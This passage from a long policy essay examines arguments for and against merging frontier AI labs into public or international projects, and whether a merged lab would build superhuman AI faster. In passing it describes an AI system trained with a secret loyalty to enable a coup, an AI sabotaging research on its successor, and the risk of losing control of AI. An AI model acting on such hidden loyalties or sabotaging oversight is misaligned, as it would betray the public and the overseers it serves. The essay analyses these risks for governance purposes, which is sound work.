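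Hausenloy and colleagues describe how MAGIC's safety research could speed up AI elsewhere. The lab might learn to get the same capability from a much smaller opaque model, which would be easier to control. If that method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have the lab vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

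The proposal is weakest where it depends on everyone taking part. A rival six months or even two years behind could overtake a lab that may have to wait years for a proof of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the treaty, but they don't address whether it is politically feasible. They think it could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development. If China stayed out during that stage, it could overtake MAGIC by building the kind of model that MAGIC had refused to build. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that the safer designs have little empirical support so far. If nobody can supply the proof of safety, MAGIC would amount to an indefinite pause.

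Not every plan for an international lab is meant to create that kind of room. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of countries it calls "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models and is essential for protecting its members' sovereignty. A lab founded for those reasons would add a competitor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers whether such a project is a good idea before describing its preferred version, so it is more a design proposal than advocacy.

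### Advocates who want AI in public hands

Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Their main objection is to commercial motives. They argue that each company began as a safer alternative to corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Under public ownership, they write, the models would never promote brands for paying advertisers, would be trained only on properly licensed data, and would be accountable to the public through Congress.

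Schneier and Sanders propose a limit on pace. Training budgets would depend on cost and benefit to the public, and the labs would aim to make AI as useful as possible instead of pursuing AGI, a goal Schneier and Sanders call both fanciful and antisocial. They want to end rivalry because competing companies repeat each other's enormous training runs, which is wasteful and damages the environment. They do not expect superhuman AI soon, so they do not need to argue that a public lab would handle it safely.

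The speed objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to Schneier and Sanders's proposal. Their public utilities would keep serving customers, so the chips would not move to research, and a lab that had dropped AGI as a goal would have no reason to hurry toward it. The objection could still apply in two cases. Officials applying a public-benefit test could approve a very large training run if they expected it to cure diseases, unless the test also counted the risk of losing control. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that private labs may remain and pay researchers more than the civil service would. Those labs could keep pursuing AGI, perhaps with staff who had left the public lab.

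Advocates of consolidation hope that the most important models could become "open", but the word is ambiguous. If the public lab published its trained models, foreign developers could start from them, and the lab's restraint would do less to slow anyone else. If the lab instead opened the models to scrutiny, that would help outsiders check its pace.

Other supporters of public ownership would leave the companies separate. Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier) wants a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" it considers bad for citizens. The senator argues that the public deserves a share of the proceeds because AI companies built their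 products from humanity's shared knowledge.

The senator's plan could still affect pace. A government that owned half of every large AI company would get half the profits whichever one won, so it would have less reason than any single company's owners to care which came first. It could use its power over decisions to hold them all to the same speed. The managers and remaining shareholders would still gain by beating their rivals, and the government would still profit if the whole industry grew quickly. But the companies would keep their customers and separate stocks of chips, so the speed objection would not apply.

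Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, doubted the plan because they thought the companies expected to get back more than they gave up, through government policies that protected the value of the public's shares. They preferred taxing the companies' energy use and building public AI as a complement to regulation. Their August proposal for a takeover goes further but applies only if the companies fail in the market.

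In Italy, the Five Star Movement's program calls for "state-run artificial intelligence" to keep big technology companies from having too much influence over public institutions. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that this demand mixes state management of AI with national control of data, and that private Italian or European companies could in principle also provide the latter. Neither aim concerns how fast AI capabilities grow.

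*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, makes the most developed case for public AI, and it opposes consolidation. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build its own data centers and models and hire its own experts, alongside the private companies. They would also regulate the companies like utilities. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers could not own one another, and each would have to serve all customers on equal terms. These rules are meant partly to keep the private industry competitive, because Sitaraman and Pascal think firms without competition or regulation stop innovating.

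Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public lab would have two advantages because it has no commercial motive. First, government researchers could work on problems that bring in no revenue, such as veterans' benefits or AI safety, in which they say companies invest far too little. Second, if a dangerous superintelligence appeared, they would prefer that public employees encounter it first, in a closed, classified facility, because companies have an incentive to release a system before properly testing and controlling it.

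The second point is a good argument about releasing models, but the speed objection is about building them, and a classified facility would hide how fast the lab was training its next one. Catastrophes that begin inside the lab, such as a system sabotaging the research on its successor, could happen before any release.

Sitaraman and Pascal would not merge any labs, so the objection applies to them only in a weaker form. They write that the government needs to build frontier models itself to do safety research at the frontier. That would add another frontier lab, one with no paying customers. So far the worry is remote. For the Department of Energy plan they describe, the president's budget requested $455 million, about half of one percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend on compute in a year. Sitaraman and Pascal thought this was probably too little. A well-funded version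 might push the companies to move faster by competing with them or, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests, make them more cautious if it were careful itself.

Ackerman, writing in Zeteo, bases his case on who controls AI. He compares it to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He opens with Anthropic's view of when regulators should block a model's release, which he reads as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. Some readers took the column for a plan to bail out the companies, but Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he would never propose that. He wants the American left to aim at expropriating the companies, and he would send their owners away with "$20 and bus fare".

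Ackerman's reasons for changing the owner would hold whether the new owner developed AI quickly or slowly. But the comparison with weapons implies that the government would handle AI more safely than the companies do, and public ownership does not guarantee that. The government has always owned the country's nuclear weapons, yet it sped up work on the hydrogen bomb against its advisers' recommendation. Ackerman is also alarmed that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Seizing the companies would end their owners' role in that, but the security agencies would probably have a large say in what the seized labs did next.

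### Altman's remark

Sam Altman, who heads one of the companies that a merger would absorb, has also spoken well of the idea. Around the start of March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its Pentagon contract, he wrote that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he obviously didn't know and that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes the remark but gives no reason for it.

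Altman comes closest to giving a reason in what he wrote about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he believes that a democratically elected government should outrank "unelected private companies", and he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. If that is why he thought a government project might be better, his argument is about legitimate authority, like Aschenbrenner's about the chain of command, and the speed objection does not apply to it. But Altman did not connect these views to a government project himself.

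Altman set a limit on his deference by promising that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. The staff of a government project would find that promise harder to keep than a company would. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, concluded that Altman did not want nationalization at that point. Altman's later proposals, for shared limits on capability and a 5 percent public stake, would leave OpenAI a separate company. He has not made a statement that advocates could cite in support of the safety case for consolidation.

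### Which arguments the speed objection reaches

The table separates the reasons advocates give from what those reasons imply for the speed objection. Most of the implications are inferences, because few advocates discuss that objection.

| Advocate | Reasons given | Would it merge the labs? | Does the speed objection touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Speed, to stay ahead of China | No | No, because speed is the aim |
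| Aschenbrenner | Security, chain of command, speed, and a lead that could pay for safety work | Yes | Only the part about safety, and strongly if nobody spends the lead |
| Informal argument for one agency | Less rivalry, so more attention to alignment | Yes, within one country | Yes, directly |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No rivals anywhere, no safety tax in competition, a duty to stop without proof | Yes, worldwide | Only if a strong rival stays out or members drop the duty to stop |
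| Schneier and Sanders | No commercial motive, public benefit, less waste | Only OpenAI and Anthropic | Barely, because the labs keep their customers and drop AGI |
| Senator Sanders | Public ownership of shared knowledge | No | No |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Independence from companies, public goods, safety research | No | Slightly, because the government would build frontier models |
| Ackerman | A dangerous technology should not belong to oligarchs | Not specified | Only if the government hurries |
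| Altman | None given for the remark itself | Not specified | Impossible to judge |

These differences would matter if Congress considered a merger, because people who disagree about pace could vote for the same bill. A senator worried about China, another worried about losing control of AI and a third who distrusts billionaires might all support merging the labs into one public lab. They would then have to agree on its purpose. If Congress used the commissioners' wording and made American leadership the goal, those who had voted for the merger to gain time for safety would have created a lab directed to move quickly.

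## What critics of consolidation rely on

Critics of consolidation mostly object that it would concentrate power, provoke other countries or stifle innovation. Several expect a government project to move fast, but they attribute its speed to pooled chips, public money or the wish to beat China. None argues that the project would speed up because it had stopped serving customers.

### Concentration of power

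In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that centralizing AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call the question very unclear and their best guess very uncertain, and they tell anyone who is very confident that centralizing would be good, "you shouldn't be".

Critics expect a single project to gain power in several ways. It would have more resources than any lab has now, and few people outside it would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would also grow closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other companies. People elsewhere would have less access to advanced AI without competition pushing companies to sell better services to more people for less money.

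The end of product work therefore matters to Hadshar and Davidson because it would take away tools that everyone else could use to look after their own interests, not because it would free up chips for research. This objection holds even if the freed chips don't change the lab's pace, and it applies to a slow and careful lab as long as that lab keeps its best systems to itself.

Critics' most extreme worry is a coup. Someone inside the project could train an AI system with a *secret loyalty*, so that it appeared to serve the public while serving one person or faction. Hadshar and Davidson think this would probably be easier in a single project, because fewer independent experts could discover it. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in how the world uses AI.

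Congress could write limits into the project's charter, such as a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A company with competitors loses business if it withholds its best services, but a government can withdraw access it has promised. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

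Other critics worry about how this much power would affect the people who hold it. People and institutions behave well partly because they depend on others who can object or refuse to cooperate. Officials who needed nobody's cooperation would not face that pressure, even if they started with good intentions. Two or three labs could check one another to some extent, but they might also collude.

The reply that the lab could set its own pace strengthens the objection about concentration of power. That reply works only if the lab is well ahead and holds back for months, and during those months a small group of officials would control AI that nobody else could match. They could use a 17-month lead to do safety work or to seize power. Lengthening the lead therefore helps the safety case but worsens the concentration of power.

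How these effects balance out depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that consolidation cut that chance by a third but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Starting from 9 percent, consolidation would prevent 3 points of risk and add 5, so it would be a mistake. Starting from the 75 percent in Gan's main scenario, it would prevent 25 points and add the same 5, so it would be clearly worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the trade-off could go the other way and say they have not modeled it.

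### Rivalry between states

Four works that criticize a national race to build superhuman AI are relevant here because a public lab might join or start one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make people want to race also make a race disastrous. They assume, without defending it, that artificial superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival.

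An AI advantage would be decisive only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent and arrived too suddenly for other countries to keep up. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to strike first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers, in the hope that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons the rival might not strike. It might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it would need so much electricity, hardware and staff. Or the rival might believe it can still win, which means that the race is close and neither side has months to spare for safety.

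That third possibility is a serious problem for the own-pace reply. A public lab with a long lead would have time to wait, but China would have reason to attack or sabotage it in the meantime. A short lead would reduce the danger of attack but leave little time to wait. If Katzke and Futerman's assumptions hold, the worked example's 17-month lead might be the most dangerous one to have.

The critics' assumptions may not hold. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. The three find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking its nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. But they also think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves at a runaway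 pace, which is the point where a public lab would pause.

Katzke and Futerman add that if the military assumption is true, the danger of losing control of the AI is greater. An AI that could overwhelm every army would do the most harm if people lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of other countries' AI, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

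They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. A treaty with inspections is meant to raise that chance.

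In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a less hopeful game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because a rush would increase several risks, including nuclear war and AI takeover. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a country that gets AGI first may not be able to dominate the others. It might have to be many generations of AI ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got that far.

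Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint. But on these numbers a country that is unsure of its rival should still race, because racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, and both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back. The argument therefore also requires that holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back. If racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is better when it gives more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

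The critics come closest to the speed objection when they discuss safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This is an argument for O4, the premise that sooner means less safe, and it applies to a lab that speeds up for any reason, including one that has dropped its customers.

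But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are describing a developer that does not intend to stop. They argue that much safety research is useful only if developers have what they call *capability restraint*, the ability to halt or limit AI development when tests show danger. Advocates of consolidation similarly argue that a lab could act on a bad test result if it had no rivals. The two sides disagree about whether a public lab would have that restraint.

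Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a national project more directly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They compare four futures. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In the second, the US government takes increasing control of domestic AI development, perhaps by merging the labs or backing one company, and races to get far ahead of other countries. In the third, today's light regulation continues. In the fourth, countries are in a standoff, threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risks of each future by their own judgment.

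| Future | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, replacing today's companies with a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people would have dangerous models, but it would increase the risk of war and of a lasting harmful regime. The risk of losing control would be high either way, so the ratings don't support claims that a national project would raise or lower it.

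Barnett and Scher oppose the project because it would rush, but they concede much of what supports the own-pace reply. They write that centralizing could speed up the project and lengthen its lead, "enabling more breathing room". A government might also find it simpler to halt AI work at home with fewer developers to coordinate. They still reject the project because they think some safety problems may take years or decades to solve. A lead of 17 months would be ample if the work at the threshold took six months, but if it took ten years, no lead that a merger could plausibly produce would be enough, and only an international halt would allow the time needed.

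### Whether China would speed up

In the summary of their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson write that it is unclear how centralizing would affect racing between the US and China. Their best guess, however, is that racing would probably intensify, because China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal American models. The two statements are compatible, since a best guess can go beyond what the evidence settles, but quoting only the second would make Hadshar and Davidson sound surer than they are.

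An American merger can make China speed up only if China is not already going as fast as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many frontier models. Writing with Rendall in October 2026, they still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a merger that Washington described as a way to beat China could start a race.

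Some observers disagree because they think both countries are already racing in ways they can deny, such as through military contracts, export controls and close ties with company executives. In that case, a merger would reveal less to Beijing and change its behavior less. A shortage of advanced chips could also prevent China from responding fully, which Hadshar and Davidson list as one way they could be wrong.

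The Soviet atomic program is a partial precedent. It stayed small while Stalin knew of the Manhattan Project only through spies, and he made it a crash program in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. A rival may therefore react more strongly to a project's achievements than to its creation. As Barnett and Scher suggest, Beijing could also respond by threatening to sabotage the American project, which would slow it down.

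In the worked example, the leading American company would reach the threshold in month 24 without consolidation, and a Chinese lab in month 33. If both countries merged their labs and each merged lab worked 1.5 times as fast, the American one would reach it in month 16 and the Chinese one in month 22, so the American lead would shrink from nine months to six.

Six months is still twice as long as the leading company could have waited before its American rival arrived, but the public lab also reaches the threshold eight months earlier. On the estimate from Gan's scenario, it would need about 6.7 months at the threshold to make up for the safety work it had missed, so six months would be slightly too short. If China matched the merger fully, the advantage of removing American rivals would roughly cancel the disadvantage of arriving sooner.

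### Speed from public money

Another objection is that a government project would have more money than the companies. The federal government spends trillions of dollars a year, and if it decided that AI would settle a contest with China, it could spend far more on research than investors would. Other governments might respond by spending more too, and the resulting race could be more hostile than one between companies, perhaps even violent.

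This version of the speed objection applies even if the government keeps every product. Suppose a merged lab spends $90 billion a year on compute, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic spend now, and uses 40 percent of it to serve customers. Ending product work would add $36 billion worth of compute to research. Congress could add the same amount while the lab kept serving customers by appropriating another $36 billion, about half of one percent of federal spending. Critics who worry about a large budget therefore have reason to oppose even the Schneier and Sanders plan if Congress funded it generously.

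The objection has weakened as the companies' own spending has grown, and a chip shortage would limit what extra money could buy. The objection is strongest if a crisis makes Congress willing to pay whatever the project asks.

### Critics who expect a slower lab

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects government ownership of AI to make innovation stagnate, the opposite of what the speed objection predicts. In June 2026 he argued against every form of such ownership, from shares in the companies to a full takeover. In his view, markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail. Officials who controlled AI would instead have to choose which firms and techniques deserved support, and he writes that "bureaucracies excel at preserving existing structures and procedures". He also expects the United States to lose ground to its rivals.

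His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help fix it, concluded that it protected the established airlines so thoroughly that abolition was the only effective remedy. This is good evidence that regulators can shield existing firms from newcomers, but weaker evidence about the pace of a research project, since the Manhattan Project and Apollo both moved quickly under government control.

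Thierer also describes how the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He offers this as a warning about political interference, but it also casts doubt on O2, the premise that a public lab would drop product work. A government that keeps a steel plant open against the company's wishes might also keep a popular chatbot running, and the chips serving its users would then be unavailable for research.

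Thierer's other concern is free speech. If officials had a say in how companies design their models, they could influence the models' answers. He points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked. This danger would exist at any pace of development.

The economist Tyler Cowen shares Thierer's preference for private companies but does not predict how fast a public lab would advance. In March 2026, he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he trusts companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party holds power. He also fears that a government with no say over AI would eventually "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants officials to have some control, and a feeling of control, but not too much.

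Cowen argues that lawmaking is too slow for AI, which can change within weeks while Congress and federal agencies take years to act. He says an AI law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders then worried much about autonomous AI agents. He doesn't say that a government-run lab would also be slow, though one could infer it. Others do predict a slower lab, citing bureaucracy, the cost of reorganizing the companies, and the loss of immigrant researchers.

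The speed objection and Thierer's objection both count against consolidation, but they conflict about how fast a public lab would go. The speed objection relies on O3, the premise that the lab would reach superhuman AI sooner than the companies would. If the lab is faster, Thierer's forecast of decline is wrong. Each objection could be right about a different period, because pooled chips might speed the lab up for a year or two before bureaucracy and a tight budget slowed it down. Anyone who makes both objections then has to say which period the threshold would fall in.

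A critic might argue that a public lab would be bad at either speed, because a fast lab would be dangerous and a slow one would lose to China. An advocate can just as easily reply that a fast lab would gain a lead it could use for safety work, while a slow one would give everyone more time to prepare. Neither argument is conclusive without an estimate of how much faster or slower the lab would be.

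In the worked example, a public lab working at 80 percent of the leading company's speed reached the threshold three months before China. Below about 73 percent, China would arrive first. Thierer's worry about losing to China therefore becomes serious if government control makes the lab more than about a quarter slower than the leading company, even after the lab has pooled the companies' chips.

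### Which critics use the speed objection

The table lists the critics' reasons and whether they rely on faster capability growth.

| Critic | Reasons given | Opposed to merging the labs? | Do they use the speed objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Concentration of power, and a probable Chinese response | Yes, tentatively | In part: pooled chips would add speed, but the net effect is unclear |
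| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control, the end of checks and balances | Only as part of a national race | In part: a race leaves too little time to learn how to control AI |
| Barnett and Scher | Rushed development, war, authoritarian rule | Only as part of a national race | In part: merging could add speed, but that could also buy time |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Several separate catastrophic risks, less useful safety research | Only if the merged lab races | Yes, against any developer that speeds up |
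| Informal argument about money | More investment, more hostile racing between countries | Yes, under present conditions | Yes, because of larger budgets |
| R Street Institute | Lost competition, political favoritism, threats to free speech | Yes | No, because it expects less innovation |
| Marginal Revolution | More trust in companies than in government | Yes | No, and it makes no forecast of a public lab's speed |

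No critic in the table uses the product form of the speed objection. Barnett and Scher come near it when they ask what a national project could do with AI besides automating AI research. One idea is to build AI systems that can replace human workers, which might give the country a large economic advantage without making AI more capable. This would be a kind of product work, and they suggest it because it might be safer. But they do not say a public lab would be more dangerous because it lacked customers.

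The gap probably exists because these critics seldom compare a public lab with the companies' present use of their chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare a race with international cooperation, and Barnett and Scher compare a national project mainly with a worldwide halt. In both comparisons, the speed a public lab would gain by not serving customers is a minor detail. It matters most to someone who expects the companies to continue roughly as they are and wants to know whether a public lab would be better or worse.

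### How the two sides answer each other

Advocates and critics respond to each other most directly on the concentration of power. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain a government project, partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligent system would also have to be able to refuse. If it simply obeyed its operators, the few people in charge would no longer need soldiers who might refuse. Designing an AI that puts the constitution above its operators' orders requires work in law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and they doubt that a project in a race would make time for it. Aschenbrenner's essay does not address this difficulty.

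Aschenbrenner also argues that a government project is inevitable, so the country should prepare to do it well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that preparation would make sense if centralization were inevitable, but they don't think it is. They accept that rising costs may reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two labs could split the revenue and both profit. A government that wants influence can also get it through contracts, without merging labs. In the two years since they wrote, the US government has pursued contracts, voluntary agreements and company shares, which so far fits their view better than Aschenbrenner's.

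Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could do much of what a merger would to address rivalry between companies. They also expect some competition to improve safety, as when one company examines a rival's systems or publishes safety research to look more responsible. The best answer from advocates of consolidation is Aschenbrenner's doubt that regulation could keep up with a situation that changed every week. Cowen's remarks about Congress support that doubt, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks informal contact between the companies and national security officials has worked fairly well in place of new laws, though he also says this arrangement cannot last forever.

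Some advocates respond to concerns about racing between countries by saying that the government could present the lab as a project for all humanity, invite researchers from every country, and promise publicly what it would and would not use AGI for. It could also hire the companies' safety researchers to make up for its lack of expertise. Critics answer that Washington mostly talks about staying ahead of China, and the administration's statements in 2026 support this.

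Advocates of an international lab have a better reply, because critics who fear a national race often want international control themselves. Katzke and Futerman discuss a single international project as one possible form of cooperation. They also think inspectors could check an agreement not to build superintelligence, partly because a project to build it would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. By that reasoning, separating frontier research from product work would make a treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors would find it harder to tell what a company was doing if the same data centers served millions of customers and trained its next model. A lab without customers might move faster, but other countries could also check more easily whether it had stopped.
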